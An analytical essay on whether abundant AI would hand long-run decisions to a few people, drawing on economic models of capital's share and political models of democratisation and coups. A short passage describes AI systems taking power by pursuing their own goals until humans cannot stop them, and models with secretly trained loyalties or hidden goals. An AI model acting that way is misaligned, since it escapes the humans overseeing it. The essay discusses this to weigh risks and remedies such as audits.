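# Would abundant AI leave the long-term future to a few decision-makers?

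## The question, its terms and who makes the decisions today

Abundant intelligence means that artificial intelligence (AI) can do most cognitive work at low cost and in very large quantities. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made it an explicit aim. A growing body of writing on AI and politics discusses the worry that people who no longer do the work, pay taxes or serve in armies would lose their influence over decisions, including those about the very long run, to the few who control the AI.

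Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a concrete example of the idea in a September 2025 post titled "Abundant Intelligence". He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or it might give every student on earth a personal tutor. (AI companies measure data centres by the electricity they draw.) If computing power runs short, someone has to choose between the two. "No one wants to make that choice, so let's go build," he wrote, and he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

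Altman wrote that "we" would have to choose. In a post about OpenAI's building plans, "we" most naturally means OpenAI, perhaps with its partners and financiers. Patients and students appear only as beneficiaries.

Building more does resolve that particular dilemma, since at twenty gigawatts both projects go ahead. It is less clear that it resolves choices of this kind in general, partly because of Altman's own account of the economics. In February 2025 he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor: if one step takes ten times the computing power, two steps take a hundred times. Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of intelligence falls, by his estimate about tenfold a year, and people use more of it as it gets cheaper. The best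 intelligence therefore stays scarce even as last year's becomes cheap, and somebody still has to ration it. OpenAI's later post *Building Abundant Intelligence* treats matching the strength of a model to the price of the job as a normal part of the business.

Other choices would remain however many data centres were built, such as what an AI system should refuse to do and whose instructions it follows when two people's instructions conflict. Altman made a similar point in June 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and that society would have to set broad bounds on its use. He called for a conversation about those bounds but did not name a body to settle them.

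### The terms

Several of the words in this debate have looser meanings elsewhere, so it helps to fix them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | A person's or a people's real ability to make and revise the decisions that shape their lives and future | Voters pass a law, dislike the results and repeal it ten years later. |
| Power concentration | A small number of people make the important decisions with no effective check from others | Three officials direct an army and a budget through AI systems, and no court, parliament or workforce can stop them. |
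| Disempowerment | Most people lose their agency, whether to other people, to AI systems or to institutions nobody steers | A town still elects its council, but the council can no longer refuse anything to the firm that runs its water, schools and police. |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human | A company replaces its accountant, its electrician and its chief executive with machines and loses nothing by it. |
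| Superintelligence | AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field | One system outdoes the best physicists at physics and the best diplomats at negotiation. |
| Singleton | A single decision-making body at the highest level of world order, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy | A world government holds the only army, and no region can leave. |
| Lock-in | An event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before | A ruler trains every AI system in the state to enforce one constitution and block all amendments, even after his death. |

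Altman defines AGI more weakly than the table does, as a system that handles increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The table's stricter definition includes cost because an employer has little reason to replace a worker with a machine that does the same work for ten times the wage. A capable but expensive machine therefore leaves most people's bargaining position roughly unchanged.

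Power concentration is also different from unequal wealth. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. A billionaire has a good deal of power in this sense, but parliament and the courts can still check it through taxes and fines. The danger discussed here begins when those checks stop working.

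Definitions of extreme power concentration differ on whether it must be permanent. Stead and Hobbs call a case extreme only if an actor gains power through AI, uses it to disempower a majority, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, requires only that a small number of people can make all the important decisions about the future. The second definition is more useful for testing the argument because it allows for control that doesn't last. A junta, for example, might control everything for five years and then fall.

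A singleton could be democratic, such as a world federation that no army could challenge, with power spread over billions of voters. Lock-in could also happen without a singleton. For instance, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility in a note that AI could let rival states bind themselves permanently to recognise one another's regimes.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

Warnings about AI and power often fail to distinguish three outcomes. In the first, a few humans rule, with AI that obeys only them. In the second, AI systems rule because they pursued their own goals until humans could no longer stop them. In the third, firms automate because their competitors do, and ministries follow. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but eventually the economy and the state run without any person or machine directing them. This drift is usually called gradual disempowerment, though 80,000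 Hours also uses the term for cases where AI systems end up with the power.

One way to tell the three apart is to ask who could still change course if they wanted to.

The answer affects which remedies would work. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, is the obvious defence against rule by AI systems. By itself, it does nothing to prevent rule by a few humans, and it may even help them, since a general who plans a coup wants machines that obey. Conversely, 80,000 Hours argues that power-seekers who distrust their own AI may hold back for fear that it will turn on them. Perfectly obedient AI in every firm and ministry could also produce a society whose direction nobody controls. Some measures work against more than one of these outcomes. For example, an audit that searches a model for hidden goals could catch both a loyalty that an executive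 secretly trained into it and a goal that arose by accident.

However, the borders are blurry, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It gives the example of an invented company, Apex AI, whose executives come to dominate the council that directs American AI development. By 2035 their AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members learn. 80,000 Hours presents this as rule by humans because every major decision serves the executives' vision. But if the executives also depend on these systems for information, they might have trouble knowing whether the decisions still serve that vision.

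### The argument as six premises

The case for expecting a few people to decide the long-term future, and for minding it, comes apart into six claims.

1. **AI does most work.** It outperforms and undercuts people in most jobs, at screens first and with their hands later. This fails if capabilities level off, or if laws and customers' preferences keep humans in jobs that machines could do.
2. **People's influence rests partly on others' need for them.** Governments and employers listen in part because they depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This fails if votes, courts and habits of fair dealing hold up without that dependence.
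3. **Few people control the AI.** This fails if competition, public ownership or open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) spread the control around.
4. **Those few can make their control last.** This fails if rivals catch up, the rulers fall out among themselves or their successors change course.
5. **A future they decide is worse than one that many people shape.** This fails if the few turn out to govern well enough, and if having a say matters only as a means to good government.
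6. **The benefits do not make up for the loss, or people can have them some other way.** This fails if, say, narrow control is the only way to avert a catastrophic war, or to get certain medical advances in time for people now alive.

The first four claims are forecasts about technology and institutions, the fifth is a moral judgement, and the sixth is a comparison that depends on the forecasts and the judgement. An economist may reject the first claim, a political scientist may reject the second, and a philosopher may accept all four forecasts but deny that the result would be bad.

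Because the full argument needs all six premises, modest doubts about each one add up. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 53 per cent. These inputs are made up to show how quickly confidence falls as premises are added. The probabilities are conditional because the premises are not independent. An intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress that comes from AI systems doing the research that improves AI, would make the first premise more likely, and it could also give one developer a lead large enough to support the third and fourth.

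Power could also become concentrated without every premise in the chain being fully true. A small group that controlled enough military AI might seize a government while most people still had jobs, when the first premise was only partly true. Refuting one premise therefore refutes this argument but does not show that power will stay where it is.

There is also a gap between what AI could do and what will happen. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and even odds that machines would actually have taken over all human labour by 2116. Question wording may account for part of that 69-year difference, and the survey predates the current models, so neither date deserves much weight. Still, many of the same experts apparently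 expected people to go on working for decades after machines could do everything.

### Who decides now

No country, company or person today comes close to making all the important decisions. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts from October 2026, puts United States output at $32.64 trillion, about 25.5 per cent of a world total of just over $128 trillion. China's is $21.55 trillion, about 17 per cent. Those figures use market exchange rates. After adjusting for what money buys in each country, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China the larger share of world output in 2025, at 19.6 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for the United States, which has 4.3 per cent of the world's people. Market rates are probably the better guide to who can buy advanced chips abroad, and adjusted figures to who can pay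 for soldiers and power stations at home.

Neither share is extraordinary by past standards. In the long-run series in Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), the United States peaked at 29.7 per cent during the Second World War and the British Empire at nearly a quarter in the nineteenth century. According to 80,000 Hours, a country would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Companies are far smaller. Walmart, the largest by revenue in the same analysis, has revenue equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output, and even that overstates its share, because revenue includes the cost of what it buys from suppliers.

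Power is divided among states, but many ordinary people have little say within them. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, David Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.6 billion people in electoral democracies at the end of 2025. These countries hold free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, and the people they elect really govern. Another 0.6 billion live in liberal democracies, which also have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties. The two groups make up 26 per cent of humanity, down from 50 per cent in 2005. The other 6 billion people live in autocracies. The classification of a few large countries strongly affects these totals. India, which the report classes as an electoral autocracy, has about 18 per cent of the world's population by the IMF's figures, so counting it as a democracy would raise the democratic share to about 44 per cent. On either count, most people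 have no secure means of removing their rulers, even while the world still needs their work.

AI systems in late 2026 can do a large part of what people do at a screen. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026), writing for OpenAI, describes the company's GPT-6 Astra as state-of-the-art in operating a computer, browsing the web, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. At the end of October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's model first overall in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), chiefly for complex reasoning, knowledge and scientific tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead, by 62 points to 59, on the firm's index for coding agents, which are programs that carry out programming jobs with little supervision. These tests don't cover tasks such as wiring a house or nursing a patient, which the strict definition of AGI includes.

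Few companies build systems at this level, but none had a commanding lead that autumn. In Artificial Analysis' test of office work, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from three other developers, all beat Google's model. Kimi's lead over it was 69 points on the Elo scale, a rating system used in chess. By the standard formula, Kimi would be expected to win about six in ten comparisons between the two.

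Fewer companies control the hardware that AI runs on. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If Altman's choice between cancer and tutoring had to be made tomorrow, much of the decision would fall to those three companies and the customers who rent capacity from them.

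Developers also decide who may use a finished model, and when. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google at first limited the model to selected cyber defenders. On 10 November, thirteen days after the model took first place in the ranking, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that Google was opening it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. There is a good case for giving defenders early access to a model that could also help attackers, but Google chose which defenders got it and how long everyone else would wait.

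## How automation could move income and wealth to the owners of AI

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, the money it used to pay in wages goes partly to its customers, as lower prices, and partly to whoever owns the machine. Workers as a group have mostly benefited from automation so far, because machines made the remaining human work more valuable. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI will probably end this pattern. They expect that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

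Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. In his account, the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, and only shocks such as large wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulation limited itself, but probably right about the future, because AI would remove that limit.

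### Why accumulation has limited itself

Capital here means everything productive apart from labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory's equipment or a data centre. Up to now capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so when the rich save and buy more hammers, the return on each hammer falls and carpenters' wages rise. If the return falls fast enough, the owners' total income falls even though they own more hammers.

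How fast they fall depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma), which measures how strongly firms switch to machines when labour becomes relatively expensive. The economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). If wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

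The standard model keeps this elasticity constant. With capital K, labour L and a number a between 0 and 1 that sets the starting shares, output Y is

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

If firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, capital's share of income, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r.

If the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so more capital per worker shrinks capital's share. If it is above 1, r is positive and the share grows. At exactly 1, the share stays the same, and the formula for output takes a different form, called Cobb–Douglas.

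The table applies this to an economy where capital starts with 35 per cent of income and capital per worker then rises tenfold, while technology and the number of workers stay the same. Output, wages and owners' income all start at 100.

| Elasticity | Capital's share afterwards | Output | Wage per worker | Total income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 146 | 213 | 21 |
| 1 | 35% | 224 | 224 | 224 |
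| 2 | 63% | 309 | 176 | 556 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 84% | 415 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts the owners' income to about a fifth of what it was and more than doubles wages. If the elasticity is 2, the same increase raises the owners' income more than fivefold. Wages still rise by about three quarters, but labour's share of income falls from 65 to 37 per cent.

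Most of the evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital does not substitute easily for labour in the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense if labour was the bottleneck.

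Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output and earned a low share of income. If capital and labour were complements, scarce capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the pattern may reverse after corrections for depreciation, prices and housing.

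In rich countries, though, capital's share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent even as capital per worker multiplied, and nobody has seen it fall to 5 per cent. The usual explanation is that technology raised what each worker could do roughly in step with capital, so the effective amount of L in the formula grew along with K.

### What full automation would change

Once robots can operate, repair and build other robots, an extra machine no longer needs a worker, so earnings per machine fall more slowly as machines are added. The elasticity of substitution rises above 1, and saving by the rich starts to increase their share of income instead of reducing it. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, and some might earn a lot.

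Trammell, in a separate post on wages under full automation, argues that labour's share of income falls sharply in almost any economic model, but that wages could rise or fall. In his simplest example, output is (√AK + √BL)², where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B stand for the technology that makes each more effective. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 in this case, and every new robot raises wages a little. If robots replace people perfectly and output is AK + BL, a worker earns B however many robots there are.

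Wages fall in Trammell's models when robots and people compete for something that does not expand, such as land. They can also fall when investment shifts away from the equipment workers use. Suppose a firm can invest in office equipment for its staff or in a data centre that needs no staff, and the data centre improves much faster. The firm shifts money to the data centre until an extra dollar would earn the same return in either. Its staff then have less equipment, so they produce less and earn less. If robot-only production keeps improving without limit while the technology that helps people does not improve, wages fall towards zero.

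Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income, but he doesn't think it follows that the share would reach 100 per cent. In his view, that would require either capital that substitutes perfectly for labour or capital that grows without limit. Perfect substitution doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because in the table it leaves workers with 16 per cent, and their share approaches zero only as capital keeps growing. The dispute is therefore about whether capital would keep growing.

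For that to happen, new capital has to earn enough to cover its depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting, no matter how much capital exists. Albrecht thinks leading AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year, largely because next year's chips make this year's obsolete, and he puts the savers' return at 3 per cent or more. A new $100 machine would then always have to yield at least $33 a year. If the yield falls below that, accumulation stops and capital's share settles, perhaps at 70 or 80 per cent.

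A hurdle of 33 per cent is probably too high for the economy as a whole, since buildings and power lines last much longer than chips. But Albrecht is right that nobody has shown returns would stay above *any* hurdle indefinitely, and a shortage of land or energy could lower them. This point is decisive for whether labour's share reaches zero, but it matters less for most people's bargaining position, because an economy in which 70 per cent of income went to a few owners of capital would already be very different.

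Albrecht adds that a tax on capital, the remedy Trammell and Patel favour, could lower wages while people still work, because savers would fund fewer of the machines that make workers productive.

### Would people find new work?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that human work would disappear. He notes that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810, and about 1 per cent did two centuries later. Machines took over the farm work, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects a similar shift with AI, partly because people want art, entertainment and company from other people.

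I don't think the farming example carries much weight against full automation.

Displaced farm workers moved to jobs that machines could not do, but full automation means no such jobs are left. People's preference for human company is a better argument that some paid work would remain, because no improvement in robots would remove that preference.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, has tested that preference. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he described an experiment that measured how much people would pay for an art print, with real money at stake. They would pay much more for a unique print when told that a person had made it than when told that AI had. When the researchers said there were 500 copies, the amount people would pay dropped a lot for the human print and did not change for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection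 with the artist. He would put a doctor in the same category if patients pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a person, even when AI has done the rest of the job.

Whether this could keep labour's share from falling depends on what people buy as they get richer. If they soon have all the automated goods they want, they will spend the rest on work done by other people, and labour's share could even rise. Trammell accepted in the same interview that it "could go either way", but he expects people to keep finding new automated things to buy. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago who knew only horses, yurts, yoghurt and singers, and who might have predicted that very rich descendants would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

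Computing offers evidence for both sides. Patel cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even as the number of transistors grew at least a trillionfold, which looks like satiation. But Patel also pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out, because smarter models had made the same hardware more useful.

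### How the owners would pull apart

A large capital share makes incomes very unequal only if ownership is unequal, as it is now. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. They put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares, and the poorer half of the country owns 1 per cent.

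If income from capital replaced wages entirely, and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to around 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The 0.75 estimate is probably too low, because homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes almost nothing to an automated economy.

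The gap could then widen through differences in saving alone. Suppose two families have equal wealth and live entirely on investments that return 5 per cent a year. One saves 80 per cent of its income, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. The other saves 50 per cent, so its wealth grows by 2.5 per cent. After a century, the first family's wealth has multiplied about 50 times and the second's about 12 times, leaving the first a little over four times as rich. Trammell and Patel expect much higher interest rates under full automation, which would widen the gap further. At a return of 20 per cent, the first family would be about 200 times as rich after a century.

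Differences in returns would add to this. Founders, early employees and large investors can buy into young private companies that are mostly closed to the general public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel, who link the rise to the growing value of secret technology that small investors can't assess. AI might reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value, or by pooling small savings cheaply. But new entrepreneurs currently displace some old fortunes, and that would stop if AI systems that somebody already owned took their place.

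Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their plentiful labour more productive. If labour hardly mattered to production, a country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already had. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income.

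This assumes that the owners keep what they own. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that humans survive and go on holding most of the capital, that they invest sensibly although machines can outthink them, and that property claims of any size hold indefinitely. He agrees that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, which he calls "basic math", but he doesn't believe them. He argues that if the law lets AI systems own property, they will be the best investors and will end up with the capital, and that if it doesn't, they will have trouble doing business at all.

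This is a serious objection to the forecast that the heirs of today's billionaires will own the galaxies. But ordinary people would lose their wage income whether the capital went to billionaires or to machines. Property rules could change in their favour, though. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would let everyone live in greater material wealth than people know today, if somebody could still impose it. He would happily accept a long life and a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, but he fears that extreme inequality would let wealth turn into power.

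### What the 2026 figures can show

American workers' share of income fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), from 63.9 per cent in early 2000. This is the lowest share in a series that goes back to 1947 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Corporate profits rose 9 per cent in the same quarter.

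Labour's share is even lower by another measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts pay and benefits at just under half of gross domestic income, so 2026 is on course to be the only year below half since 1929. The two figures have different bases, so the gap between them does not mean that labour lost another three percentage points in three months.

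The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of the decline in labour's share of income. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that labour's share of nonfarm business income has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Roughly 7 to 10 of the 11 points lost since 2000 had therefore gone more than a decade before the current AI systems existed. Imas mentioned a paper that found no long-run fall when the accounting rules are held constant. He also said that the employment rate for Americans of prime working age was at its second-highest peak ever, behind the one in 2000. Labour's share of income can fall while the employment rate stays near its record.

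The evidence on young workers is thin. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, on signs that AI may be replacing labour in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers". Barr also saw little displacement overall, and IANS's *US* (2026) reports his view that AI was making some workers more productive and creating new occupations. Imas was more sceptical. He said jobs for junior software developers were still growing, though slightly more slowly than before, and demand for senior developers had if anything risen. That would fit a technology that does beginners' tasks and complements experienced workers, making them more valuable but doing little to help beginners.

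Mild effects now are weak evidence against large effects later. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with technology that already existed, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. More importantly, all these figures come from an economy that still needs people almost everywhere, so we can't tell from them how income would be divided in an economy that didn't need people.

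Trammell suggests a more direct measure, which is to trace a product back through its whole supply chain and add up what goes to labour at each stage. Measured this way, capital's share for American computers and electronics has been steady at around 50 per cent. Under full automation it would reach 100 per cent for at least some products, but he knows of none where it has.

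## How citizens could lose their hold on governments that no longer need their work

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax on the owners of AI could keep everyone comfortable, if someone can still impose it. For most of history, hardly anyone could tax the rich on behalf of the poor, because the rich ran the government. This changed in much of Europe in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. If elites did this because they needed or feared ordinary people, that reason could disappear once machines do the work and the fighting.

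### Why elites gave up power

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elite acted mainly out of fear of revolution. The 1832 reform followed two decades of riots. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no need. After a sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of July 1866, it passed the 1867 Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927.

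Extending the vote works as a commitment to keep redistributing after a revolutionary threat has passed, because the vote is harder to take back than a promise of payments. A frightened elite could have tried to buy people off without it, but such threats rarely last, and people who expect the elite to stop paying once the threat ends will not settle for a promise.

A constant threat of revolution can therefore delay democracy. If revolution is always close, the elite has to keep paying citizens, so its promises become believable and it can keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and got a welfare state decades before it became a real democracy in 1919. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the proposition containing the exact threshold, so the mechanism is safer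 to rely on than the threshold.

Other historians think fear of unrest mattered less. Elites may have come to believe in equality, parties may have extended the vote to beat their rivals, or the middle class may have pushed the reforms through. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, and they call the American evidence more mixed. The more these causes mattered, the less democracy depends on citizens' ability to riot.

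Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), reduce the decision to revolt to one inequality:

θ > µ

Here θ (theta) is the elite's share of national income, and µ (mu) is the share that a revolution would destroy. Citizens divide 1 − θ among themselves now and would divide 1 − µ after winning, so they gain from a revolution when θ is greater than µ.

An invented example illustrates the rest of the model. National income is 100, and the elite makes up 10 per cent of the population and receives 40 per cent of the income. A revolution would destroy 33 per cent of national income. A democracy would tax all income at 30 per cent and distribute the money equally, with no waste. The elite could promise the same tax while keeping power, but it would have only an even chance of keeping its word.

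| What happens | Citizens' total income | Elite's total income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60 | 40 |
| The elite promises to redistribute | 64.5 on average | 35.5 on average |
| Revolution | 67 | 0 |
| Democracy | 69 | 31 |
| Repression that costs everyone 30 per cent | 42 | 28 |

Citizens would rather revolt than accept the promise, but they would rather have democracy than revolt. The elite can't stop them with promises, and repression would leave it worse off than democracy would, so it gives them the vote. If repression cost less than 22.5 per cent of income, the elite would choose repression. In general the break-even cost is

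κ̃ = [τ(θ − δ) + δC(τ)] / θ

where τ is the tax rate that citizens would vote for, δ is the elite's share of the population and C(τ) is the share of income that taxation wastes. This is simply the fraction of its income that the elite would lose under democracy. The same expression gives the break-even cost of a coup against a democracy that already exists.

In this model, democratisation therefore requires moderate inequality. People in a very equal country have too little to gain from revolt, while the elite in a very unequal one has so much to lose from democracy that it prefers to use force.

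### If machines replace workers and soldiers

Citizens can't strike once machines have replaced them at work, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model most of their power comes from their numbers. People without jobs can still riot, and they may have more reason to. If automation raised the elite's share of income from 40 to 90 per cent, the citizens' share would fall from 60 to 10 per cent, while a successful revolution would still give them 67 per cent.

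Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution with enough participants always succeeds. If it can fail, and failed rebels end up with nothing, people gain by revolting only when the chance of success is greater than (1 − θ)/(1 − µ). This threshold is 60/67, or about 90 per cent, in the original economy and 10/67, or about 15 per cent, in the automated one. People who have lost their wages should therefore be willing to revolt with a much lower chance of success.

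Replacing soldiers with machines, by contrast, would discourage revolt. In June 1989 China's leaders used tanks to crush the protests in Tiananmen Square. Six months later the Romanian regime sent the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides. A ruler who relies on human soldiers always runs some risk of that happening, and machines that obey every order would remove it. If automated forces cut a revolution's chance of success to 5 per cent, revolt would no longer be worth the risk even for people who had lost almost everything.

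Repression would also get cheaper because an elite that no longer depended on workers' output would lose no money when those workers were in prison or on strike. Meanwhile, democracy would cost the elite more. If it received 90 per cent of national income, a 30 per cent tax would take about 27 per cent of its income, after counting the share paid back to it, and voters with so little income would probably want a higher rate.

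Citizens of a democracy already have the vote, so coups matter more to them than revolutions. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy fully consolidated if a coup would always cost the elite more than it saved them in taxes. When a coup would cost less, a democracy may survive by keeping taxes low enough that the elite has no reason to overthrow it. They cite a suggestion that parties in El Salvador offered less redistribution in the 1990s because they feared a coup. AI could put rich democracies in a similar position, where elections continue but any party that wants to govern is afraid to tax the owners much.

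The same formula also allows a more hopeful outcome. If AI makes a country so rich that voters are content with a 5 per cent tax, democracy costs an elite with 90 per cent of the income only about 4.4 per cent of it. The elite would then gain from repression only if it were very cheap or if they valued it for its own sake. But this requires voters to stop at 5 per cent, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model they would not, because the tax rate they want rises with inequality.

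### Whose support a leader needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory starts from the winning coalition, of size W, which is the group whose support a leader needs to stay in office. This coalition is part of the selectorate, of size S, which is everyone with some formal say in who leads. In a democracy, W is roughly the number of voters it takes to win. In a military dictatorship, it may be a few dozen officers.

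A leader can spend money on private rewards for a coalition of essential supporters, such as cash or licences, or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as courts and clean water. A billion dollars split among 1,000 supporters gives each of them a million dollars. Split among ten million, it gives each of them $100, and most people would prefer the clean water. Leaders with large coalitions therefore govern better, even if they are no kinder than other leaders.

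When W/S, the winning coalition's share of the selectorate, is small, supporters also risk more by helping to overthrow the leader, because they may not get a place in the next coalition. If a coalition of 1,000 is drawn from a selectorate of ten million, the chance of a place is about one in 10,000. Supporters therefore stay loyal for modest rewards, and the leader can keep the rest.

If AI replaces the soldiers, police and tax collectors in a dictatorship, many of them drop out of the winning coalition and the leader no longer has to please them. In a democracy, the winning coalition stays the same size at first, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's. It shrinks only if the leader can ignore an election. Ignoring an election currently takes the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse, so they protect the voters' place in the coalition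 even though no constitution describes this as their role. Automation could remove that protection without any change to electoral law.

A very small coalition has its own dangers for a ruler. Suppose running the machines takes ten engineers, and only twenty people have the necessary skills and access. W/S is then one half, so an engineer who joins a plot has a good chance of keeping the position under the next ruler. The ruler would have to pay these people extremely well and would probably still worry about being overthrown. Ordinary citizens would gain nothing from this, since they are not among the twenty.

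### Is AI revenue like oil revenue?

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work, such as oil. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because people can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would get no financial return from schools. Parents might still want human teachers, but they wouldn't get them if nobody funded the schools.

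Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that rich countries should worry when their own revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's.

The loss of wage taxes could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of output:

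(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 49 per cent of output when capital earns 35 per cent of income. It falls to 18 per cent when capital earns 80 per cent, the top of the range Albrecht suggested for an economy with advanced AI, and to about 5 per cent when capital earns 95 per cent.

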